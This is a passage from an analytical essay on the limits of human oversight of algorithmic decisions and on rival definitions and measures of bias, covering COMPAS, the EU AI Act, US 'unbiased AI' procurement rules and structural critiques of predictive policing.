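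Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing. The court was concerned about the tool's accuracy and defendants' right to due process, but relied on judges' discretion to address both. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because judges have no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to affect the sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court can't assume that the sentence would have been the same without it.

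The contradiction is not quite as complete as Green suggests, because a judge can give a score some weight without letting it decide the case, as with an expert's report. Green's stronger objection is his evidence that people who see a risk score tend to give more weight to risk without noticing, so a judge may wrongly believe that the score made no difference.

Green also argues that effective oversight could make matters worse if the system's purpose is unjust. A police force that corrected every false match would have a stronger case for using facial recognition to watch a whole city. The argument is a reason not to let oversight replace the decision about whether to use a system, but it is not evidence that oversight fails to catch errors.

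Some regulators share part of this concern. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It warned in a paper on automated decisions (EDPS, 2025) that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be wrongly blamed for an accident over which she had limited control, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

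One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was losing water. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that stop at their mistakes.

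Elish sees the same danger in self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, soon faced possible criminal charges. A few well-known accidents are enough to show that an oversight role can expose someone to blame without giving them much control, but not how often operators are blamed unfairly.

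Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software's suppliers also blamed the officers. The detective should have checked more carefully, but the department had chosen to use a system that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### Claims of a "human in the loop"

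In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise how organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people. They define "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, as language that makes an AI system look safe by mentioning a human without showing what that person does. In a control loop, such as the one between an operator and a remote robot, a person receives information and sends back instructions, but someone kept "in the loop" by colleagues may only receive information. A company can therefore use the phrase for either a caseworker who decides every claim or a manager who receives a weekly email.

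Such vagueness can bring legal advantages. Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions made solely by machines, although the *SCHUFA* ruling narrowed that loophole. The European Commission's proposed AI liability directive, since withdrawn, would also have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues therefore advise asking whether the person helps train the system or make decisions with it, what effect they have, and what evidence there is of that effect.

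These are useful questions, but the paper overstates one piece of evidence. It takes the 2024 meta-analysis to show that better AI may lead to worse outcomes. The analysis found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone. It did not find that the combination got worse as the AI improved, and people gained more over working alone when the AI was better than they were.

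### The people whom the definitions leave out

Other critics point out that definitions of oversight rarely count some of the people who work on AI systems, including the often low-paid workers who label training data and check outputs. Green, citing research by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, notes that AI still relies on human assistance even where organisations present it as a replacement for workers.

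McClune (2026) writes in the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you* that OpenAI, for example, relies on hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and grade the model's answers. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the company had fired several contractors for using AI to do the grading. If so, AI produced some of the grades that were supposed to shape the model with human judgement.

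Graders like these influence how a system behaves for millions of people, but they usually cannot stop it or block its release. The AI Act requires deployers to give their overseers training, authority and support, but it does not require the same for contractors who grade a model's answers before deployment. A provider could therefore comply with the oversight rules while paying graders so little per answer that they have no time to read each one properly.

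Not all of the overlooked workers are low-paid. McClune describes senior staff who lost their jobs to AI and returned as contractors to supervise the software, often at higher rates. They probably make better overseers than most, since they know how to do the work. But a company that no longer trains junior staff will eventually run out of people with that experience.

### Rules that expect overseers to fail

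Green opposes letting governments run algorithms unsupervised. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. To do so, it would run experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the written justification, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. After that, the agency would keep monitoring how staff override the algorithm.

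For the housing benefit software, this would mean measuring the caseworkers' detection and false override rates before the city relied on their oversight. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine similarly call for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. The main difficulty is practical, because a small city may not be able to afford such experiments, and caseworkers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual. Cities that buy the same software could share the cost, although their working conditions would differ.

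In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. Democracies check officials through elections, limits on their powers and court review, and these checks can increase people's trust in government. Laux applies the same idea to overseers in six principles, including that they justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively.

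Collective decisions can change the number of errors considerably. Suppose two caseworkers, each with the rates in the opening example, review every case independently, and the city overrides the software only when both want to. Together they would catch 8 of the 50 errors (16%) and wrongly override about 1.5 of the 950 correct results (0.16%), reducing the total from 50 errors to about 43.5. If either caseworker could override the software alone, the total would rise to about 92. Real caseworkers see the same file and score, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the benefit of requiring agreement would be smaller. Requiring agreement would also leave most of the software's errors in place, which is hard to defend when those errors are wrongful refusals.

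Gaube and colleagues accept much of the evidence against individual overseers, and respond by spreading oversight across real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Much of Green's criticism does not apply to the systemic and compliance layers, because he uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. For example, an analyst who compares a year of decisions could find that caseworkers were overriding too many correct results, which no caseworker could learn from her own files.

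The group also says that a person in any layer needs to have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able to intervene in the time available. In the experiments, people failed at several of these points. Many programmers did not notice the hidden defects, and the recruiters and bankers followed the generic AI even though they knew it could discriminate.

More layers of oversight will not help if the people in them have the same incentives. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the city measures its caseworkers by the number of claims they close and its analysts by the money they save, nobody in either layer has much reason to look for people whose claims the software wrongly refused.

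## Bias as a measurable property of data and models

Most AI ethics frameworks treat bias as a skew in data, models or staff judgement that people can find, measure and reduce. They disagree about whether a skew has to be unfair to count as bias.

### Whether bias has to be unfair

The glossary of the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines defines bias as an "inclination of prejudice towards or against a person, object, or position". Such bias can be good or bad, intentional or unintentional. The group uses a separate term, "unfair bias", for bias that leads to discriminatory or unfair outcomes, and asks developers to avoid only that kind.

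ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI, defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. The definition does not mention prejudice, and treatment includes perceiving, representing, predicting and deciding.

NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts with the statistical meaning of bias, a systematic distortion of a result, as opposed to random errors, which balance out on average. It also quotes a more general ISO definition, the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth. In this statistical sense, an AI system is biased if it is systematically inaccurate. NIST considers the statistical view too narrow to cover all the risks of bias in AI.

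Much of this work builds on "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. They reserve the word "bias" for systems that both systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. By their definition, marking down applicants with ethnic surnames makes a credit program biased, but turning down people who rarely pay their bills does not.

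Two invented features of the city's software show how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | Offers phone help to every claimant over 75 | Underestimates everyone's rent by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| EU glossary | Arguably bias, but not unfair bias | Probably not bias |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias | Not bias, because it treats everyone alike |
| Statistical definition | Not bias | Bias |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Not bias, because the reason is a fair one | Not bias, because it favours nobody |

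The ISO definition makes bias easiest to test for, since an analyst can report a difference without judging it. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition is closer to what most people mean by "bias", but an analyst cannot determine by measurement whether the reason for a difference is fair.

### Where bias comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by its origin:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from individuals, and usually exists before the system does. A lender might ask for a loan program that marks down people from poor neighbourhoods.
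- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers turn human matters into code. If a database of possible transplant patients fills several screens, doctors may favour the people on the first one.
- Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their society no longer match the design. A cash machine with long written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where few people can read.

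NIST's risk framework also divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias can be present in datasets, an organisation's practices and the wider society. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias affects how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information, so it would include automation bias. None of the three requires prejudice or an intention to discriminate.

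The first two categories roughly match pre-existing and technical bias, but NIST has no separate category for emergent bias. Having one would help anyone planning tests, because a developer cannot find emergent bias before release. Suppose the supplier tested the city's software on long-term tenants, and a new university then brought in thousands of students who move every year. The software could start to treat frequent moves as suspicious without anyone changing its code.

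NIST also warns that a system can still be unfair after its developers have reduced harmful bias. For example, its predictions might be balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities cannot use it.

### Ways to compare two groups

Suppose the city uses its software to choose housing benefit claims for investigation. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each. Half of the claims in group A contain a serious error, compared with 20% in group B. The software catches 60% of the faulty claims in each group, and 60% of the claims it flags in each group are faulty.

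| Number of claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Faulty but not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Correct but flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Correct and not flagged | 300 | 720 |

Whether the software is biased depends on which numbers the analyst compares.

| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all claims flagged | 50% | 20% |
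| Equal opportunity | Share of faulty claims caught (true positive rate) | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged claims that are faulty (positive predictive value) | 60% | 60% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of correct claims flagged by mistake | 40% | 10% |

A fifth measure, equalised odds, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups, so this software fails it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines equalised odds by the true positive and *false negative* rates instead. This is a mistake, because those two rates always add up to 100%, so the measure would be identical to equal opportunity.

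The same paper describes two approaches that don't compare results across groups. Fairness through unawareness means leaving characteristics such as race or sex out of the model. It often fails because other data can indicate these characteristics, as a person's district can indicate ethnicity. Fairness through awareness means treating similar people similarly, but somebody has to decide who counts as similar.

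### Why the measures conflict

The supplier can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, even though a claimant who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to the software can fully resolve this. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that are faulty, TPR the true positive rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FPR the false positive rate. Then

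FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the software correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* claims. For each of these, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV correct claims. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the total number of correct claims, (1 − *p*) × *N*. For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10%.

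If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, any difference in *p* produces a difference in FPR, unless the software never flags a correct claim or never catches a faulty one.

The city could require a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, which would allow 50 wrong flags in group A. If the software still caught 300 faulty claims there, 86% of its flags in group A would be right, compared with 60% in group B. The software would also have to be much more accurate for group A than it is now. If the city instead kept the share of correct flags in group A at 60%, the software could catch only 75 of the group's 500 faulty claims, or 15%.

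Demographic parity can force errors even when the software can identify every faulty claim. If the city flagged 350 claims in each group, it would have to flag 150 correct claims in group B and leave 150 faulty ones in group A unflagged.

More accurate software reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the true positive rate and positive predictive value were both 90% in each group, the false positive rates would still differ, at 10% and 2.5%.

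No formula can determine which measure to use, because each protects a different interest. Investigators need reliable flags, while claimants who have done nothing wrong don't want to be investigated. Demographic parity makes most sense to someone who doubts the recorded error rates, perhaps because the city has always checked group A more closely. Some critics go further and object that measuring bias this way means taking unjust institutions for granted. Amsterdam had to choose between the measures when it tested a welfare model for bias.

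### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova's result became famous because of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
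| Of those who reoffended, rated lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk rating meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups, as the last row shows. Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared predictive values. Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that a tool cannot satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

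The proof explains only part of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and white defendants, though people sometimes cite it as if it cleared the tool. COMPAS also rated 72% of Black reoffenders as higher risk, but only 52% of white reoffenders. If it had rated 62% of reoffenders in each group as higher risk, and 61% of its higher-risk ratings had been correct for each group, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of about 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants. On this rough calculation, the different reoffending rates account for about 16 of the 22 percentage points between the groups. The figures measure reoffending by new arrests or charges, which may not track crime equally well in both groups.

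ProPublica could measure these gaps without seeing the model, but the model's secrecy kept anyone from finding out which factors produced them.

### What the AI Act requires providers to examine

The EU's AI Act uses the word "bias" without defining it. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the amended Act's opening chapter, contains some 70 definitions, but none for bias. Article 10 instead singles out biases by their likely consequences. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

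Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any such biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the place and setting where they will encounter it.

Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. If the city investigates one district five times as often as another with the same error rate, its records will contain about five times as many errors from that district. Software that learns from those records may then send even more investigators there.

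Article 10 mostly concerns data, though, and good data does not prevent every unequal result. In the example of groups A and B, the false positive rates would still be 40% and 10% if the supplier had trained the software on a perfect sample of both groups. For systems that do not learn from data, such as a set of hand-written rules, the article applies only to the data providers use for testing.

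The Act also does not name a fairness measure. Teodorescu and colleagues, who work partly from the 2021 draft, argue that this ambiguity creates legal risks that will deter investment. They propose a public dashboard that shows several measures for each product, with yearly self-assessments and a flag showing whether an independent body has audited them. Publishing several measures would make it harder for the city's supplier to report the 60% figures and leave out the 40%. But in their scheme the user selects the fairness criteria, so the deployer would still choose which failures matter.

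Lawmakers have good reason not to impose a single measure of bias in a law that covers hiring, policing and benefits, because the measures conflict and the right choice depends on the harm. They could still require providers to say which measure they used and why. The delayed technical standards may eventually do this.

An analyst must know each person's group to fill in any of these tables. If the groups are ethnic, for example, she must rely on the exception for sensitive data, which the European Union's 2026 amendment widened and moved from Article 10 to Article 4a.

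The analyst may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. She must protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, limit who can see it, and delete it once she has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 that such uses remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity.

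According to the amendment's preamble, providers of high-risk systems can rely on Article 4a to prepare before their duties begin. A supplier could therefore test its benefit software for ethnic bias now, although it does not have to until December 2027.

### "Unbiased AI" in American procurement

The US federal government has adopted a very different idea of bias, which concerns the opinions in a language model's answers. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

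- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

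Under the order, a model is biased if it departs from the truth or from neutrality. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the DEI concepts that it says can distort a model's output. NIST's framework treats closely related ideas as sources of bias that developers should manage. A developer who follows NIST's advice and corrects for systemic bias could therefore add bias as the order defines it.

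OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. It kept both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and documents summarizing the model, system or data. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and about any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

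The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, spent most of 2026 trying to put this into a standard clause. The law firm Baker Botts reported that an early draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as prohibited dogmas. Another firm, Jenner & Block, reported that the June draft referred only to "ideological dogma". Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections in August, including some to the principles themselves.

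The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

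The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that requires compliance with the White House directives. The memo also provides model contract language that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters can argue that a government should not pay for software that misleads its own staff, and that a few widely used models could slant what millions of people read. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, offers some evidence of a slant. It summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only the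 right-leaning side. These results depend on which issues the testers chose and how they labelled the answers, but they are so one-sided that they are hard to dismiss.

The order is also milder than its title. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions or specifications that shape a model's answers, so in practice much of the order is a transparency rule.

Software companies objected that the rules were unworkable. 商傳媒 reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that language models produce probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, and GSA's final wording is close to that standard.

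Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but thinks the enforcement is weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate their own models, sends users' complaints to the vendor, and requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable. She points to the government's continued use of xAI's model Grok despite its record of producing conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. That record should have prompted a review if the principles applied evenly.

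Hickok also doubts that language models can determine what is factual. This objection to the rule is too strong, because testers can check a model's answers against established facts however it produces them, though neutrality is much harder to test.

Some American states increasingly require companies to test AI for bias in the form of unequal effects on demographic groups. Baker Botts warned that GSA's early draft could conflict with this approach, because an official might have treated such a testing programme as prohibited ideological content. The final version of the clause makes this less likely, but it does not define "unsolicited ideological content" in a way that rules it out.

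The two principles can also conflict, much as the fairness measures do. Suppose a tester asks a model to assess one claim from each main party, and only one of the claims is true. A truthful model has to treat them differently, but a tester who simply compares the two answers would count the difference as bias. The tester can avoid this by choosing pairs of claims that deserve equal treatment, but choosing them takes political judgement. Under GSA's June draft, the government could have kept its test questions secret until it used the results against a contractor.

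## Bias as a product of unequal institutions

Fairness measures mostly compare a system's results with records that an institution already keeps. Critical scholars ask why those records look as they do, and whether the institution should be making such decisions at all. They define a system as biased if it serves an unjust purpose or perpetuates an existing inequality, even if its error rates are the same for every group. They often describe such inequality as structural injustice, meaning that the ordinary practices of schools, employers, banks and other institutions together leave one group worse off, even if nobody breaks a rule or wishes the group harm.

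*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a paper on the ethics of algorithms, gives the example of a bank that approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The gap disappears when analysts compare applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. But minority applicants do worse on these factors because of discrimination in education, housing and work. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the bank approves 80% of high-income applicants and 30% of low-income applicants, regardless of ethnicity.

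| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| High-income applicants | 60 | 20 |
| Low-income applicants | 40 | 80 |
| Approved, out of 100 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 16 + 24 = 40 |

An analyst who compares people with the same income finds no bias. A structural critic looks at the 60 and the 40 and asks why so few members of the minority have high incomes. The bank may be right about who will repay, but its refusals add to a wealth gap that earlier discrimination created. The paper presents both reactions and argues against imposing an egalitarian account of bias.

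*Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, argues that an algorithm is unjust if people use it for objectives that undermine patients' equal respect and dignity, whether or not it is biased in a technical sense.

### When the data records past treatment

Some of the structural critics' best evidence comes from policing, where the outcome a model predicts partly reflects past police activity. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same demographics as the real ones. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was about equally common in each racial group. Yet two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

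Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold policing software. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral. In the simulation, it targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software predicts "future policing, not future crime".

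A model like this can still do well on most fairness measures. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 residents in each of two districts commit a drug offence. The police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a tenth in the second, so their records list 100 offenders in the first and 20 in the second. A model that reproduces these records perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both districts when judged against those records. But it identifies only 50% of the people who committed an offence in the first district and 10% in the second. A test of demographic parity would reveal a gap, but the police could answer that the first district has five times as much recorded crime.

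New records do not necessarily correct the old ones. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), by Ensign and colleagues, explains why by modelling patrol decisions as draws from an urn. The urn might start with three red balls for the first district and one blue ball for the second. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When crime is equally common in both districts, the first district's expected share of patrols stays at 75%, however long the process runs. When crime is even slightly more common in the first district, its share drifts towards 100%.

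The police could correct some of this by counting crimes per patrol. If 75 patrols in the first district found 15 crimes and 25 in the second found 5, both districts had a rate of one crime per five patrols. The correction works only if officers look equally hard in both places, which critics doubt.

### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, not of the software inside them. They name five "traps" that designers who overlook this can fall into.

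| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that has to be fair | A developer tests a bail tool but not how judges use it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not suit | A court adopts a tool designed for a court with different problems |
| Formalism | Assuming that mathematics can capture all of fairness | A developer satisfies one fairness measure and calls the tool fair |
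| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people and institutions around it | Judges who see risk scores start to value preventing crime over rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution involves technology | A court predicts who will miss a hearing without asking whether poverty is the reason |

Because of the framing trap, a fairness guarantee can fail once people act on a tool's ratings. Suppose a bail tool rates 30% of each of two groups as high-risk. If judges detain everyone rated high-risk in the first group but release a third of those in the second, they detain 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. The detentions then violate demographic parity even though the tool's ratings satisfy it.

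Formalism is a problem because fairness often depends on how and why someone made a decision. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. American regulators use a guideline that a hiring test looks suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. Some researchers have turned this guideline into a formal measure of bias, but in court it is only a first step. The employer can defend the test as relevant to the job, and the rejected applicant can respond that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative.

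Selbst and colleagues call it a category error to apply "fair" to technology apart from its social context. That seems too strict. A model can introduce a new disparity, and an engineer who finds it has learned something useful even if the court has other problems. Their practical advice is more moderate. They say designers should include at least one social element, such as the judges, in whatever they test. For the housing benefit software, that would mean testing it together with the caseworkers.

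### Individual wrongdoers and single categories

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that research on algorithmic fairness has inherited three weaknesses from American antidiscrimination law.

The law tends to focus on a "bad actor" who caused a particular harm. Engineers do much the same when they trace unfair results to bad data or a bad algorithm. In the bank example, no person or dataset is at fault, so anyone taking this approach would find nothing to correct.

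The law also tends to consider one category, such as race or sex, at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or white women. The same problem can go unnoticed in a hiring model, as these invented figures show.

| | Applicants | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 50 | 25% |
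| White women | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Black men | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Black women | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The company hires 30% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, 30% of men and 30% of women. Separate tests for race and sex would show no disparity.

Some researchers respond by testing every combination of characteristics. Hoffmann considers this an improvement but says it misses Crenshaw's larger point about how institutions create and rank such categories. For a rejected applicant, though, the improvement is considerable, because the test would expose the 10%. Its main limit is practical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, most of them too small to compare reliably.

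The third weakness is a focus on rights, opportunities and resources at the expense of concerns such as dignity. Hoffmann cites Safiya Noble's account of the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls". The search engine was not distributing jobs or loans, so an analyst would have had no approval rates to compare. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin uses the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing more objective than older forms of discrimination.

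Hoffmann also points out that equal error rates can have unequal consequences. Suppose software wrongly accuses 100 people in each of two groups. If 80 people in the richer group appeal successfully but only 30 in the poorer group do, 20 false accusations remain in the richer group and 70 in the poorer one.

### What researchers mean by bias in language models

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues examined how their own field used the word "bias". They collected 146 papers on social bias in software that processes written language, all available before May 2020. They classified the harms that each paper gave as its motivation and the harms that its techniques could measure or reduce.

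| Type of harm | Papers citing it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of resources or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other harmful representations | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper could count in several rows, and the table omits 20 surveys and frameworks. The largest mismatch is in the first row. Many papers warned that biased language software could deprive people of jobs, but very few measured anything like that.

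Only 23 papers, or 16%, had a vague motivation or none, but 32% had no apparent moral concern and often treated bias as a performance problem. Even papers with a clear motivation often failed to explain who would be harmed and how. Some used "racial bias" to mean that software associated African American names with unpleasant words, which concerns what a text says about people. Others used it to mean that software rated African American English as more offensive, which concerns how software treats the people who write it.

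Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also recommend drawing on research about language and social hierarchy, and working with the communities affected. The counts predate today's chatbots and provide little evidence about current research, but the first recommendation still applies. For example, the American government's paired political prompts measure a difference between a model's answers, but a tester still has to explain whom the difference harms.

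### Relational ethics

In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) objects to the idea that bias is a deviation from a correct description of the world. If a dataset accurately describes an unjust society, "correcting" it requires deciding what it should describe instead. Birhane proposes a relational ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another rather than from abstract principles. This approach draws on Black feminist thought, the African philosophy of ubuntu and a branch of cognitive science.

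According to relational ethics, designers should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, because those people's experience helps them recognise harms that designers miss. Data scientists should also put understanding before prediction. In the example of the city where half of group A's benefit claims contained a serious error, software can predict which claims are faulty, but officials could also ask claimants why they make so many mistakes. If the form requires a fixed monthly income and most people in group A work irregular hours, a better form might prevent more errors than investigations would.

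Birhane says the article is a call for critical examination and does not offer a list of solutions. This is a fair choice for a philosophical article, but it leaves hard questions open, such as what a designer should do when the people affected disagree.

### Whether debiasing diverts attention

*Beyond Debiasing* (Balayn and Gürses, 2021), a report commissioned by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that legislators who rely on technical corrections for bias let AI suppliers decide what counts as discrimination and when the suppliers have done enough about it. Balayn and Gürses add that this reliance shifts attention from whether an organisation should use a system to how its supplier can improve it.

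Balayn and Gürses recommend independent audits that affected people can trigger, and bans on some harmful systems. They also want any test for discrimination to assess the system's objectives. The final AI Act bans a few practices but lets providers choose the fairness measure, the kind of discretion Balayn and Gürses warned about.

In a thesis published by Stanford Law School, Deman (2026) similarly describes the Act as a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical matter and is poorly suited to preventing discrimination, which is a legal and moral concept. Deman also identifies a gap concerning emergent bias, which appears only when a system is in use. Deman nevertheless gives the Act a supporting role, because existing EU law still determines whether someone has suffered discrimination. This partly answers the charge of diversion, since a claimant can still sue the city even if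 a supplier has reduced technical bias. However, officials may still assume that a system that passes a test needs no further scrutiny.

### How a structural claim could be wrong

The dispute over predictive policing shows how critics can make an untestable claim by treating every possible result as evidence of injustice.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of 20 small areas to patrol, forecast by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analyst's, but recorded crime was also about twice as high, and arrests per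 crime were no higher.

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the ethnic pattern of arrests much worse than the analysts did. It could not show whether both followed the same unfair pattern, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime instead of drug crime, and those reports mostly come from the public. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that public reports can be skewed too, since some neighbourhoods report more of their crime than others.

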